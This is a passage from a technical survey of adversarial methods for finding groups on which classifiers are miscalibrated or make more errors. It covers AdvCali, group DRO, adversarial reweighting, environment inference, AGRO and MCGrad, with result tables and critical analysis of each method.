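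This is again the gap between multiaccuracy and multicalibration. The finder can close it in principle, since it receives the corrected logits and could put answers with confidence 0.9 and answers with confidence 0.5 in separate groups. Wang and colleagues prove that Group-ECE becomes the ordinary ECE when the groups are the confidence bins and the absolute difference between confidence and accuracy replaces the squared one. But covering 15 bins within each of several kinds of node would take many more groups than the 4 to 16 they tried.

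Squaring also gives more weight to groups with large gaps. A tenth of the inputs with a gap of 0.3 counts as much as the other nine tenths with a gap of 0.1, since both contribute 0.009. With absolute gaps, the larger group would count three times as much. Group-ECE is still an average over all groups, so it doesn't measure the worst one. A group with 1% of the inputs and a gap of 0.5 contributes only 0.0025.

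### What a perfect adversary would measure

With unlimited data, Group-ECE and the quantity that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar maximise have the same upper limit, the mean of the squared miscalibration field. In the example this limit is 0.01, and the true groups reach it.

A perfect correction would lower the Brier score by exactly that amount, so a calibrator facing a perfect finder would in effect be minimising the Brier score of its confidence. It could do that without an adversary. Cross-entropy is also a proper score, and in the example it already favours 0.8 on A and 0.6 on B. An adversary can therefore help only when the data are limited, the calibrator is limited, or training with the ordinary loss goes wrong.

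*Adaptive Calibration for Fair and Performant Facial Recognition* (2026) argues that a calibrator that outputs the true probability given its inputs is calibrated on every group those inputs determine, without group labels or an adversary. It adds that a model fitted to finite data has no such guarantee. Limited capacity, regularisation, estimation error, a shift in the data, or inputs that no longer contain the information about a group can each leave the model miscalibrated on that group.

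This casts doubt on one of Wang and colleagues' explanations, their suggestion that existing methods fail on some groups because cross-entropy pushes up the score of the correct class and so encourages confidence. Cross-entropy also penalises confident mistakes, and with enough data its best solution is the true probability. A shortage of labelled nodes or a calibrator that cannot separate the groups seems a better explanation.

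With little data, a group loss might help by averaging out noise before the calibrator fits it. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar found that averaging residuals recovered rapidly varying patterns that direct prediction missed. When the groups don't overlap, their network maximises a quantity identical to Group-ECE. But they penalise small neighbourhoods to keep the network from fitting noise, and AdvCali has no comparable penalty on small groups.

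When the groups are given, the opponent's best move has a formula, and the game reduces to ordinary minimisation. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Shape-Adaptive Conditional Calibration for Conformal Prediction via Minimax Optimization*, show this for prediction sets that should miss the true answer 10% of the time. The opponent picks a number f_k for each group k, and its payoff is:

Σ_k (n_k / n) · (f_k · m_k − f_k²)

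where m_k is the group's miss rate minus 10%. The best choice is f_k = m_k / 2, which leaves a quarter of the sum of each group's share times its squared gap. That is Group-ECE with coverage in place of accuracy, divided by four. If the sets cover 95% of one half of the inputs and 85% of the other, the payoff is 0.05² / 4 = 0.000625. A learned opponent is only needed when nobody has specified the groups, as in AdvCali.

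### Results on eight graphs

Wang and colleagues tested AdvCali on eight standard graphs of papers, products and researchers, with 2,708 to 34,493 nodes. The classifier was a two-layer graph convolutional network (GCN). They ran each experiment five times with different random splits, labelled 15% of the nodes, and chose the calibrators' settings by cross-validation on those nodes. In the main comparison, AdvCali used GATS as its calibrator, so plain GATS is the same calibrator without the adversarial term.

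The table gives mean ECE in per cent. "Best rival" is the best of six other calibration methods on each graph, and the last two columns cover only the quarter of nodes with the most links.

| Graph | Uncorrected | GATS | Best rival | AdvCali | Uncorrected, most links | AdvCali, most links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 7.47 | 4.34 | 4.15 | 3.59 | 7.50 | 6.16 |
| Citeseer | 9.02 | 4.73 | 4.50 | 4.39 | 9.21 | 6.35 |
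| Pubmed | 4.97 | 1.22 | 1.14 | 1.10 | 1.60 | 2.57 |
| Photo | 2.01 | 1.63 | 1.60 | 1.56 | 1.49 | 1.86 |
| Computer | 3.69 | 2.48 | 1.63 | 1.53 | 2.25 | 2.78 |
| CS | 2.60 | 1.51 | 1.51 | 1.44 | 2.94 | 1.92 |
| Physics | 1.70 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| CoraFull | 7.77 | 4.65 | 4.25 | 3.95 | 6.67 | 6.03 |

AdvCali had the lowest overall ECE on all eight graphs, but its lead over the best rival was always small enough that their one-standard-deviation ranges overlapped. On Cora, for example, AdvCali scored 3.59 ± 0.63 and SimCali, the best rival, scored 4.15 ± 0.98, a difference of about one standard error if the runs were independent. AdvCali's range was separate from that of plain GATS only on Computer, where the adversarial term cut ECE from 2.48 ± 0.52 to 1.53 ± 0.27.

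The consistency of the results is more persuasive than any single difference. Wang and colleagues repeated the test with another classifier, GraphSAGE, and added the adversarial term to two calibrators, GATS and a plain GCN. Including the first experiment, they compared calibrators with and without the term 24 times, and mean ECE was lower with the term every time. Some gains were tiny, such as 2.00% to 1.98% on CS. The largest was on CoraFull, where ECE with GATS fell from 7.69% to 4.89%. The comparisons are not independent, because they share the same eight graphs, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the results.

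AdvCali is harder to compare with newer methods. *HoTS* (2026) compares nine calibrators on 17 datasets with ten random seeds each, but doesn't include AdvCali. GATS came between third and sixth on each of four further types of classifier. The paper's own method, which lowers the temperature of nodes whose neighbours probably share their class, came first on three of them and second on the other. Beating GATS by a modest margin would therefore not guarantee a lead today.

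Results on well-connected nodes were mixed. AdvCali left these nodes worse calibrated than the uncorrected classifier did on Pubmed (where calibration error rose from 1.60% to 2.57%), Photo and Computer. The paper's text lists Physics instead of Photo, but in the reported figures Physics improved. GATS had raised the error on Pubmed's well-connected nodes to 4.44%, and AdvCali removed about two thirds of that increase.

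Cancellation may explain part of the remaining calibration error. The uncorrected classifier was overconfident on well-connected nodes only in the upper part of the confidence range. If it was underconfident on those with lower confidence, the two errors could cancel, so a group of well-connected nodes could have a residual near zero and add almost nothing to Group-ECE. The reported error would still include both errors because it is computed over 15 confidence bins.

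Wang and colleagues also measured ECE by class. Across the two group measures and eight graphs, AdvCali was the best calibration method in 13 of 16 cases. In two of those cases, the well-connected nodes of Pubmed and Computer, the uncorrected model had even lower error, so AdvCali had the lowest error overall in 11.

### How much of the gain comes from the adversary?

The adversarial term adds both a loss on group averages and an adversary that chooses the groups. To separate their effects, Wang and colleagues trained a version in which the group finder and the calibrator both minimise Group-ECE. This version had a higher ECE than the adversarial one on Cora and Citeseer, the two smallest graphs, and they conclude that adversarial training is important.

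The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a finder can minimise Group-ECE trivially. In the running example, it only has to give every answer equal memberships. The errors then cancel, the group term becomes zero, and the calibrator trains on cross-entropy alone. So the experiment shows that an adversarial finder is better than one that can make the errors cancel, but not that learned groups are better than fixed ones. Showing that would require AdvCali to beat the same loss with groups based on degree, confidence or k-means clusters, or a loss that simply adds a Brier score.

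Chung and colleagues had already tried something close to fixed groups in regression. They trained on batches deliberately grouped within the training set as well as uniform random ones, and this improved a measure called adversarial group calibration. That measure does not involve an adversary either. *Uncertainty Toolbox* (2021) describes the procedure, which draws 20 random groups of each size from the test data and records the worst calibration error among them. Random groups are a poor way to find a systematic fault. Twenty random groups of 100 from the 1,000 answers would typically include one with a residual of about 0.09 in size whether or not A and B existed, because that figure depends only on how many answers are right.

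In another ablation, training on Group-ECE without cross-entropy did worse than training on cross-entropy without Group-ECE. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a weak signal for classification, but classification accuracy can't have suffered, because a positive temperature doesn't change a node's top class. A more likely reason is that Group-ECE constrains only K averages, which very different sets of temperatures can satisfy. Replacing the squared gap with the absolute gap also made results worse.

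The weight λ needed tuning. On CS and Photo, ECE fell as λ rose from 0.1, then increased again at higher values. On Computer and Pubmed, results were similar with 4, 8, 12 and 16 groups. Extra groups had hurt Yang and colleagues' cooperative method, but they harm AdvCali less because it fits no parameters to individual groups beyond the finder's own weights. The results could also be similar because the finder leaves the extra groups unused, but nobody reported the group sizes needed to check this.

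### Inspecting the learned groups

To see what the finder had learned, Wang and colleagues assigned each node to its highest-membership group and computed each group's mean degree. The spread of these means grew during training and then levelled off on Pubmed and Computer, where high-degree nodes were hard to calibrate. It soon shrank on Cora, where degree mattered less. Cora's hard-to-calibrate class became concentrated in particular groups, while the corresponding class on Pubmed stayed evenly spread.

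These trends fit the claim that the finder adapts to each graph, but they are indirect evidence because they show that the groups differ in degree or class, not in calibration error. The finder receives the graph as an input, so its groups could differ in degree for reasons other than calibration error. On Pubmed and Computer, well-connected nodes were worse calibrated after correction than before, so separating nodes by degree was not enough to fix their calibration.

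A researcher could test the finder directly by lowering the confidence on a known set of nodes, hiding the set from the finder, and measuring how much of it the finder recovers. Measuring the residuals of the learned groups on held-out nodes would be even easier. In these benchmarks, the 85% of nodes treated as unlabelled have known classes, but the paper reports no calibration error for any learned group on those nodes.

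The third missing test is to replace the real outcomes with random ones drawn from the model's own probabilities, which would show how much Group-ECE the finder can produce from noise. With K groups fixed in advance and n labelled nodes, chance alone gives an expected Group-ECE of about Kσ²/n, where σ² is the variance of one residual. Cora has about 406 labelled nodes in this set-up, so with 16 groups and an accuracy near 80%, this is about 0.006. That corresponds to a typical gap of 0.08 per group, as large as the uncorrected ECE on that graph. A finder that picks its groups to maximise the gaps could produce an even higher Group-ECE without any real miscalibration.

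The choice of labelled nodes may also matter, because the paper's notation uses one labelled set for both the classifier and the calibrator. If the experiments did the same, the classifier's accuracy on those nodes would be too high, and the residuals would make it look more underconfident than it is on new nodes. The calibrator would then tend to raise confidence, which is the mistake GATS made on Pubmed's well-connected nodes.

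### Adversaries for calibration outside graphs

*Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2021), a predecessor of AdvCali, separates the search from the training. It keeps a trained classifier fixed, gives every training example a soft membership in two groups, and adjusts the memberships to maximise a penalty. The penalty is the slope of a group's loss with respect to a number that multiplies the classifier's outputs, measured where that number is 1. If the outputs are logits, multiplying them changes the temperature, so the penalty is large for groups that need a temperature other than 1. In the running example, the slope is −0.085 on A, +0.085 on B and zero overall. A new model then trains on the groups found.

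Creager and colleagues also tried updating the model and the group memberships in turn, as AdvCali does, and found no benefit. They point out that the groups keep changing in such a game, while the final model should behave well on all the groups found along the way. They wanted a model that ignores misleading features rather than a calibrated one, so their result may not hold for AdvCali. But searching for groups only once takes less compute, and the AdvCali experiments lack this obvious baseline. Their memberships can also depend on the labels. For a related measure that compares outcomes within confidence bins, they show that the best split puts the positive examples in one group and the negative ones in the other.

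In 2026, Bao and colleagues kept the game but specified the groups or attributes. The opponent can use an attribute that is missing when the system makes predictions, because only the calibration stage needs it. They tested this on the crime dataset that Kearns and colleagues used, with 650 communities for training the predictor, 650 for calibration and 694 for testing, over 100 random splits. With the racial make-up of communities hidden at test time, their method gave more even coverage across racial groups than three other methods. They also prove that when groups are fixed in advance, a group's coverage error shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of its number of calibration examples, while AdvCali has no comparable guarantee.

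In their simulations with two-part outcomes and a target of 90%, their method's worst local coverage was 85.6%, against 84.0% for the best rival. The root-mean-square coverage error was 0.037, against 0.046. Part of this gain comes from their method's ability to change the shape of the prediction sets, rather than from the adversary. The rivals could only rescale their sets.

*Segment Anything with Robust Uncertainty-Accuracy Correlation* (2026) trains a model that outlines objects in images against an opponent that alters the images instead of choosing groups. The opponent searches for changes that make the model confident about pixels it gets wrong or unsure about pixels it gets right. The model learns to raise its uncertainty on the first kind of pixel and lower it on the second. The two train together through gradient reversal, which flips the sign of the gradient before it reaches the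 opponent, so that one training step updates the model to lower the loss and the opponent to raise it. This tests the model's confidence on inputs that resemble the training images but aren't among them, whereas a group finder can only sort the examples it has.

*MT-CC* (2026) learns soft groups without an adversary, for classifiers that acquire new classes over time. It fits a grouping network and one temperature per group to minimise the same log loss, as in Yang and colleagues' method. It uses half of the validation data to learn the groups and the other half to refit the temperatures, a safeguard that AdvCali doesn't have.

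An adversary that raises a model's loss rather than its calibration error can make the model's confidence less reliable. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026) examines a method of this type that gives more weight to whichever known group has the highest loss. For harmless comments that mention white people, the method raised the mean predicted probability of toxicity from 0.214 to 0.253. With this method and a simpler reweighting method, 1.5% to 4.3% of harmless comments that mention an identity group received a probability above 0.99, compared with none under ordinary training. A filter that automatically deletes comments above that threshold would remove them, and the ranking measure usually reported for such comments doesn't detect the problem.

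## How can an adversary find groups on which a model makes more errors?

AdvCali searches for groups where confidence and accuracy disagree. An older family of adversarial methods searches for groups where the model's loss is high, whether or not its confidence is right. In the running example of 1,000 answers at confidence 0.7, the model is right on 80% of group A and 60% of group B. After a correction changes the confidence to 0.8 on A and 0.6 on B, an adversary that targets calibration finds no error in either group. But the log loss is still 0.673 on B and 0.500 on A, so an adversary that targets loss keeps choosing B. To reduce B's loss further, the model has to get more of B's questions right, so these methods retrain the model instead of adjusting its confidence.

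### Group distributionally robust optimisation

The starting point is group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, which needs a list of groups. It trains a model to minimise the worst-group loss, which is the average loss on the group where that average is highest:

min over θ, max over g: E[ℓ(θ; x, y) | group g]

where θ stands for the model's parameters and ℓ for the loss on one example.

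In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) adapted this to large neural networks. For their Waterbirds dataset, they pasted photographs of birds onto backgrounds so that most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, the task is to tell blond hair from dark, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. A network can get a low average loss by relying on the background or the person's sex, but it then fails on the few images that don't fit the pattern.

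The algorithm keeps a weight for each group. At each step it raises the weights of groups with high loss, rescales all the weights so they sum to one, and updates the model using each example's loss multiplied by its group's weight.

At first this did not improve accuracy on the worst group in CelebA, which was 41.1% with both group DRO and standard training. A large network can fit every training example, so the training loss was close to zero in every group and the adversary had no high-loss group to give more weight. Stopping training before the network fitted every example raised worst-group accuracy to 88.3% with group DRO but lowered it to 25.0% with standard training, because standard training minimises the average loss, to which the rarest group contributes little.

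Giving every group equal weight from the start is simpler, and on CelebA it did nearly as well as group DRO (83.3% against 88.9%, after tuning both). On MultiNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, equal weights gave 64.8%, slightly worse than standard training (66.4%), while group DRO reached 77.7%. Fixed weights can't be adjusted during training when some groups turn out to be harder to fit than others.

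### Why an adversary over single examples adds little

An adversary could give each example its own weight, which would avoid the need for a list of groups. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, prove that this has almost no benefit in classification.

Suppose the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and the adversary may at most double any example's weight while keeping the average weight at 1. It doubles the weight of every wrong answer. A model with 300 wrong answers out of 1,000 then has a weighted error of 60%, and a model with 290 has 58%, so the model with the lowest ordinary error still has the lowest weighted error. The weighted error also doesn't depend on which groups the errors fall in. If groups A and B have 500 examples each, a model with 100 errors on A and 200 on B has a weighted error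 of 60%, as does a model with 150 on each. An adversary that has to choose a whole group would give the first model an error of 40% and the second 30%.

Networks train on a smooth loss such as log loss instead of counting errors, but this doesn't fix the method. With unlimited data and an unrestricted model, the adversary leaves the best decision for each input unchanged. For finite data and two classes, Hu and colleagues show that a solution of the adversarial problem is also a solution of ordinary training with a steeper loss, which makes the classifier more sensitive to outliers.

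To fix this, they make the adversary give all the examples in a group the same weight. They tested this on four datasets, merging the original classes into broader ones so that the original classes became subcategories, and measured the error under the worst allowed shift in the mix of subcategories. On all four datasets, this error was lower than with ordinary training when the adversary reweighted whole subcategories, but higher when it reweighted single examples. On a letter-recognition dataset, reweighting subcategories lowered the error under the worst shift from 52.1% to 43.0% but raised the ordinary error from 17.5% to 34.2%.

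Hu and colleagues expect the user to supply the groups. Later methods try to avoid this by restricting the adversary in another way, much as Hébert-Johnson and colleagues restricted the class of groups.

### Adversarially reweighted learning

Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, keep a separate weight for every example, but a small model has to compute it. This adversary takes the example's features x and label y and returns a number f(x, y) between 0 and 1. The weight is:

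λ_i = 1 + n · f(x_i, y_i) / Σ_j f(x_j, y_j)

where n is the number of examples. No weight can fall below 1, so every example keeps contributing, and the average weight is always 2. If f is 0.9 on a quarter of the examples and 0.1 on the rest, the weights are 4 and 1.33. The classifier and the adversary train in turn. The classifier lowers the weighted loss, and the adversary raises it.

The adversary can only give an example a high weight by also giving high weights to other examples with similar features and the same label. It therefore gives a lot of weight to errors concentrated in one region and little to scattered errors. An adversary with more capacity can pick out smaller regions. Lahoti and colleagues found that a linear adversary worked best on their small datasets, since a more flexible one can overfit to outliers. However, a linear adversary given only the length and subject of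 a question would miss group B in the running example, just as a linear auditor did.

The method was tested on data about census incomes (Adult), law school admissions (LSAC) and reoffending (COMPAS). Race and sex were removed from the data and used only to evaluate the results. The table gives AUC, which measures how well a model ranks positive examples above negative ones.

| Dataset | All people, standard | All people, reweighted | Worst group, standard | Worst group, reweighted | Smallest group, standard | Smallest group, reweighted |
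|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.898 | 0.907 | 0.867 | 0.881 | 0.875 | 0.942 |
| LSAC | 0.813 | 0.823 | 0.790 | 0.798 | 0.824 | 0.832 |
| COMPAS | 0.748 | 0.743 | 0.674 | 0.658 | 0.774 | 0.785 |

Only the gain for Adult's smallest group is large, and performance fell for the worst group on COMPAS. An earlier method that concentrates on the examples with the highest losses, whatever their features, did much worse on LSAC and COMPAS, with worst-group AUCs of 0.683 and 0.616. This fits the result of Hu and colleagues. Noisy labels are a likely cause, since mislabelled examples also have high losses.

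Lahoti and colleagues attribute the failure on COMPAS partly to the groups being hard to recognise. A linear model could predict race from the other features and the label with an accuracy of 0.90 on Adult and 0.94 on LSAC, but only 0.61 on COMPAS. These accuracies are hard to compare, because always guessing the most common race would also be accurate on a dataset where one race dominates.

### Environment inference

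The method of Creager and colleagues, which anticipated AdvCali by searching for groups on which a fixed classifier needs a different temperature, was also meant to reduce errors. The idea behind it is an invariance condition. If Φ(x) is what a classifier extracts from an input, then inputs with the same Φ(x) should have the same label frequencies in every group:

E[y | Φ(x), group 1] = E[y | Φ(x), group 2]

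Suppose a classifier looks only at the background of a bird photograph. The adversary can put the images whose background matches the bird in one group and the rest in another. A water background then always means a waterbird in the first group and never does in the second, which is the largest possible violation. A new model that has to do well on both groups can't rely on the background.

The search adjusts soft memberships by gradient ascent to maximize this violation. On Waterbirds, it put most of the mismatched images in the same group. Creager and colleagues then trained a new model with group DRO on the inferred groups, which raised accuracy on the worst real group from 60.3% to 78.7%, compared with 84.6% when they used the real groups. On CivilComments, a set of online comments that a model classifies as toxic or harmless, accuracy on the worst real group rose from 61.6% to 67.0%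 with the inferred groups, compared with 69.8% with the real ones.

They also compared environment inference with adversarial reweighting, on a version of the census data in which race and sex help to predict income during training but mislead at test time. Test accuracy was 31.1% with standard training, 61.3% with reweighting and 78.8% with environment inference, which also gave better calibrated predictions. Reweighting allows for changes in the mix of groups, but in this test the relationship between these features and income changes.

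Retraining on the inferred groups helps only if the first classifier learned the wrong feature. Creager and colleagues showed this with coloured digits, where colour predicts the label in training but misleads at test time. When they gave a quarter of the digits wrong labels, colour predicted the training labels better than shape did. The first classifier learned colour and scored 13.8% on the test set, and retraining raised this to 68.4%. When fewer than a tenth of the labels were wrong, the first classifier learned shape and did well. The search then found groups in which shape did not predict the label, and the retrained model did badly.

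The pooled data don't show which of two predictive features will stop being predictive. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove in *ZIN* that a method can't learn invariant features without given groups unless it has extra information or built-in assumptions. Environment inference assumes that whatever the first classifier learned is the shortcut.

### AGRO

*AGRO* (Paranjape, Dasigi and colleagues, 2022) combines group DRO with a learned group finder, a small two-layer network with a softmax that gives each training example soft memberships in m groups. The classifier minimises the worst-group loss, while the group finder adjusts the memberships to maximise it.

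The group finder receives four kinds of information about each example:

- a representation from a general pretrained model
- a representation from the same kind of model after training on the task
- the true label
- the probabilities that a classifier gave to each possible label

A large classifier makes almost no mistakes on its own training data, so its probabilities there reveal little about where it errs. Paranjape and colleagues therefore use cross-validation. They split the training data into parts, train a classifier on all parts but one, and record its predictions on the remaining part. They repeat this for each part, so every training example gets a prediction from a model that wasn't trained on it.

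Training then alternates between classifier rounds and adversary rounds. In a classifier round, the group memberships stay fixed. The algorithm selects groups in descending order of loss until they cover a share α of the data. When α is 0.2, it multiplies the losses in those groups by 5 and all other losses by 0.1. In an adversary round, the classifier stays fixed and the group finder updates the memberships.

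In practice, the classifier and the group finder alternate very little. The classifier first trains for three passes through the data with random groups, which amounts to weak standard training. The group finder then trains for one to five passes, and the classifier for another 10 to 20. Further rounds did not help and would have required recomputing all the features. Switching between the two after every batch lowered accuracy on the worst group. Creager and colleagues had also found no benefit in repeating the search.

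### Collapse into one group

When the group finder starts from a random initialization, it puts all examples into one group. The classifier then trains on all the data as if there were no groups.

The collapse happens because the printed algorithm adds up the losses of a group's members without dividing by the group's size, whereas the stated objective uses the average loss. If each wrong answer in the running example counts as a loss of 1, group B has a total loss of 200, while a single group containing everything has 300, the highest total possible. Under averages, the single group would be the adversary's worst choice, with an average loss of 0.3 compared with 0.4 for B.

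Paranjape and colleagues solve the problem by first training the group finder for ten passes to reproduce clusters from the mixture model in *Domino*, which clusters examples by representation, label and prediction. The adversarial search then starts from groups that already have uneven losses.

The printed update in the adversary round is also odd, because it gives the groups with the highest loss a weight of only α and the others a weight of 1, then raises the weighted total. Taken literally, this moves examples out of the highest-loss groups, moving the hardest ones fastest. That may help prevent another collapse, but it isn't the same as maximising the worst group's loss.

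The final groups were nevertheless better for training than the clusters they started from. On MultiNLI, accuracy on a known weak group was 74.0% with standard training, 76.8% with group DRO on the clusters and 79.2% after the adversarial search. Adding the general pretrained representation raised it to 80.6%. On Waterbirds, training on the clusters reduced accuracy on waterbirds on land from 90.2% to 77.4%, and the search raised it to 94.7%.

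### Choosing a model without group labels

Earlier methods that infer groups used examples with known groups to choose their settings or decide when to stop training. These choices can greatly change accuracy on a rare group while barely changing average accuracy. Paranjape and colleagues instead choose the version of the classifier that does best on the worst groups their group finder identifies in the validation data.

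On MultiNLI, AGRO scored 82.3% both with this approach and when choosing by the known weak group. GEORGE, a method that clusters examples and then applies group DRO, rose from 54.3% to 76.0% when it could use the known group. Part of AGRO's lead in the main comparison therefore arises because the other methods lacked information they normally use, though on MultiNLI AGRO stayed ahead even when they had it.

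It is unclear whether AGRO needed no group labels. One part of the appendix describes choosing α by accuracy on the known worst groups, and another describes using only the discovered groups. How α was chosen matters because α and the number of groups were the two settings that affected the results most.

### Where AGRO won and lost

The table shows percentage accuracy on known weak groups. JTT ("just train twice") trains a model, then trains again with more weight on the examples the first model got wrong. "Labels as groups" is group DRO with one group per class. The last column shows group DRO with real groups, using only those for the first weak group listed for each dataset.

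| Weak group | Standard | JTT | Labels as groups | AGRO | Known groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI: negation words | 75.8 | 71.9 | 76.1 | 82.3 | 84.2 |
| MultiNLI: overlapping words | 45.5 | 48.2 | 47.0 | 51.8 | 43.1 |
| Waterbirds: waterbirds on land | 90.2 | 83.5 | – | 96.2 | 97.7 |
| CelebA: blond men | 39.6 | 75.8 | 55.5 | 69.2 | 86.8 |
| CelebA: blond people with glasses | 53.8 | 82.7 | 78.8 | 82.5 | 82.7 |
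| CivilComments: toxic, mentions Black people | 58.3 | 40.7 | 88.7 | 72.0 | 71.7 |
| CivilComments: toxic, mentions LGBTQ people | 53.1 | 43.6 | 78.4 | 66.2 | 83.8 |

Paranjape and colleagues list the results in their "labels" column under environment inference. They used labels as groups on large datasets because they understood that Creager and colleagues had done so on CivilComments. According to Creager and colleagues' paper, though, the two groups there were the first classifier's errors and its correct answers. On Waterbirds, Paranjape and colleagues ran actual environment inference, which reached 78.8%.

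AGRO beat standard training by at least 6 percentage points on all seven of these groups, but on blond men it was still 17.6 points behind group DRO with known groups. JTT also did better than AGRO on blond men. They are so rare, and the shortcut is so strong, that repeating the training examples the first model got wrong is enough to single them out.

The second MultiNLI row shows an advantage of learned groups. Group DRO, which was given groups based on negation, did worse than standard training on sentences with overlapping words. AGRO, which learned its groups, improved on both negation and word overlap.

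On CivilComments, using the labels as groups beat AGRO by 16.7 and 12.2 points. There are only about 13 toxic comments for every 100 harmless ones, so treating the toxic class as a group gives it much more weight. Every weak group reported for this dataset consists of toxic comments, so a model that calls more comments toxic will do better on all of them. Overall accuracy was 88.0% with labels as groups and 91.2% with AGRO, so the extra detections probably came with more false alarms on harmless comments.

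Better pretraining had as large an effect as any of these methods. Standard training with BEiT, a large pretrained image model, correctly classified 90.2% of waterbirds on land. With ViT, an older model, standard training correctly classified 52.6%, and AGRO raised this to 78.9%.

Paranjape and colleagues also tested the models on other datasets for the same tasks, where nobody had catalogued the shortcuts. The gains were small and uneven. A model trained to recognise the sentiment of film reviews improved from 86.0% to 86.8% on a different set of film reviews, but fell from 88.6% to 85.2% on tweets.

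### Could people recognise the groups?

Paranjape and colleagues tested whether the groups made sense to people, using five high-error groups from each of three datasets. They showed graduate students a few examples from a group and then two more, only one of which belonged to the group. The students picked the right one 70.1% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

This evidence is weaker than 45 independent judgements, which would be enough to rule out guessing. Three students judged each of the 15 groups and mostly agreed (Fleiss kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.78), so the result is closer to 10 or 11 right out of 15. Someone guessing would get at least 10 right about 15% of the time and at least 11 right about 6% of the time.

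The researchers also used different groups in this test from the ones that had improved the classifier. They ran AGRO with many more groups, so that each had fewer than 100 examples.

Some of the groups had a clear theme. In one, the model answered "neutral" for sentence pairs that contained words like "only" or "all". In another, it answered "contradiction" when the two sentences contained words with opposite meanings. The students also edited examples in ways they expected to change the model's answer, and their edits within a group often followed a pattern, but nobody checked whether the answers changed. With 500 groups on CelebA, one group consisted of photos of a single ginger-haired celebrity whom the dataset wrongly labels as blond, so the model's predictions were correct.

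### Weights on examples and weights on groups

Adversarial reweighting assigns each training example a single weight, which can be used to look for where a model fails. On the census data, these weights clustered near 1 and near 4. The examples with weights near 4 included the misclassified people but also every high earner, even those the model classified correctly, because high earners were only 23% of the data. A high weight alone therefore doesn't show whether the model misclassified a person or the person was simply a high earner.

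AGRO can separate different weaknesses by assigning them to different groups. A developer can then measure each group's error on held-out data and look at a sample of its members. A linear adversary that weights examples from a table with named columns can also be analyzed, because its coefficients show which features and labels raise the weight. Paranjape and colleagues therefore overstate their case when they argue that weights on examples rule out this kind of analysis. AGRO's own group finder works on representations that people can't interpret, so they have to guess a group's theme from examples.

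Neither adversary can assign a new input to a group before its label is known, because both take the label as an input. The gradient-based version of environment inference learns one free parameter for each training example, so it has no function to apply to new inputs. All three methods can help train a better model or explain past mistakes, but they can't be used to warn users that a new input belongs to a group on which the model makes more errors.

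### Work from 2025 and 2026

Group DRO with known groups is still in use. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) applies it to patients grouped by which medical tests they have had. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) adds a second adversary that changes the data within each group, because a small sample may represent its group badly. Labelled groups are also still common in tuning. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) describes using the largest loss among known groups in validation data to choose how far group weights may depart from equality.

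*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses the same kind of adversary to train language models. It sorts prompts into bins by difficulty, updates the bins as the model improves, and gives more weight to bins with a high mean loss. Using the mean keeps a bin from gaining weight just by being large, the problem that caused AGRO's collapse.

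Methods like environment inference take their groups from a separate model, which Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue may have different weaknesses from the one being trained. Their method, *ProME*, uses the current model instead. It measures how much closer each example lies to the average of its own class than to the average of the other class, and splits the data at the median of this difference. In a comparison of methods with the same access to group labels, ProME raised average worst-group accuracy from 83.9% to 87.0%. It still needs validation data with known groups to refit the last layer and choose the final model.

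Methods that give more weight to hard examples are also vulnerable to attack. In *Like Oil and Water*, Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied training data to which an attacker had added corrupted examples. In one case, amplifying what looked like minority examples raised the attack's success rate from 0% to over 97%. A defence that removed suspicious examples also removed real minority examples, and in one case reduced group robustness from 55% to 41%.

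Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, use neither an adversary nor group labels. They train a classifier, split each class into the examples it got right and the examples it got wrong, and train a separate output for each part. The method assigns a new input to the part with the highest output, which gives its predicted class and group without needing its true label. Its accuracy on CelebA's worst group was 86.1%, compared with 89.3% for group DRO with known groups, but its average accuracy was 88.4%, compared with 95.7% for standard training.

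The method put 73% of blond men in the "hard" part of the blond class, but that part may still consist mostly of blond women. The training data has about 16 blond women for every blond man, and the method put 26% of blond women outside the "easy" part of their class. If half of those women went to the hard part, they would outnumber the blond men there by nearly three to one.

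## Can decision trees find miscalibrated regions without a list of groups?

A decision tree that splits only on an input's features and the model's confidence can assign a new input to a group without the true label, which the adversaries that search for high loss need. Each split is a yes-or-no test of one feature, such as whether a question has more than 20 words, and each path through the splits ends in a leaf. A leaf is therefore a hard group with an explicit definition, unlike the soft groups of a neural finder.

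MCGrad, a method from Meta, uses such leaves to search for miscalibration. Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) report in *MCGRAD* that many of the company's engineers struggled to say which groups they wanted to protect. Users of MCGrad name only features, such as age and country, and training determines how the trees split and combine them.

### Leaves as candidate groups

MCGrad corrects a trained model's confidence with gradient-boosted decision trees, a sum of many small trees in which each new tree reduces the loss left by the earlier ones. The trees take the named features and the model's current confidence as inputs. For example, one leaf might contain the short questions that the model answered with a confidence between 0.6 and 0.8. Each leaf holds a number, which MCGrad adds to the logit of every input in that leaf.

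Let h be the output of one tree. Adding a small multiple ε of it to the logits changes the average log loss by about −ε·E[h·(y − p)]. If any tree's output is correlated with the residual, adding or subtracting a little of that tree lowers the loss. So once the loss is as low as the trees can make it, every correlation is zero:

E[h(x, p_old) · (y − p_new)] = 0 for every tree h

A tree can output 1 for short questions with an old confidence between 0.6 and 0.8, and 0 for everything else. For this tree, the equation means that these questions have a mean residual of zero after the correction. The same holds for any other group and confidence interval that a tree can pick out. This would be multicalibration (calibration on every group in a class, at every confidence level) if the old and new confidences were the same.

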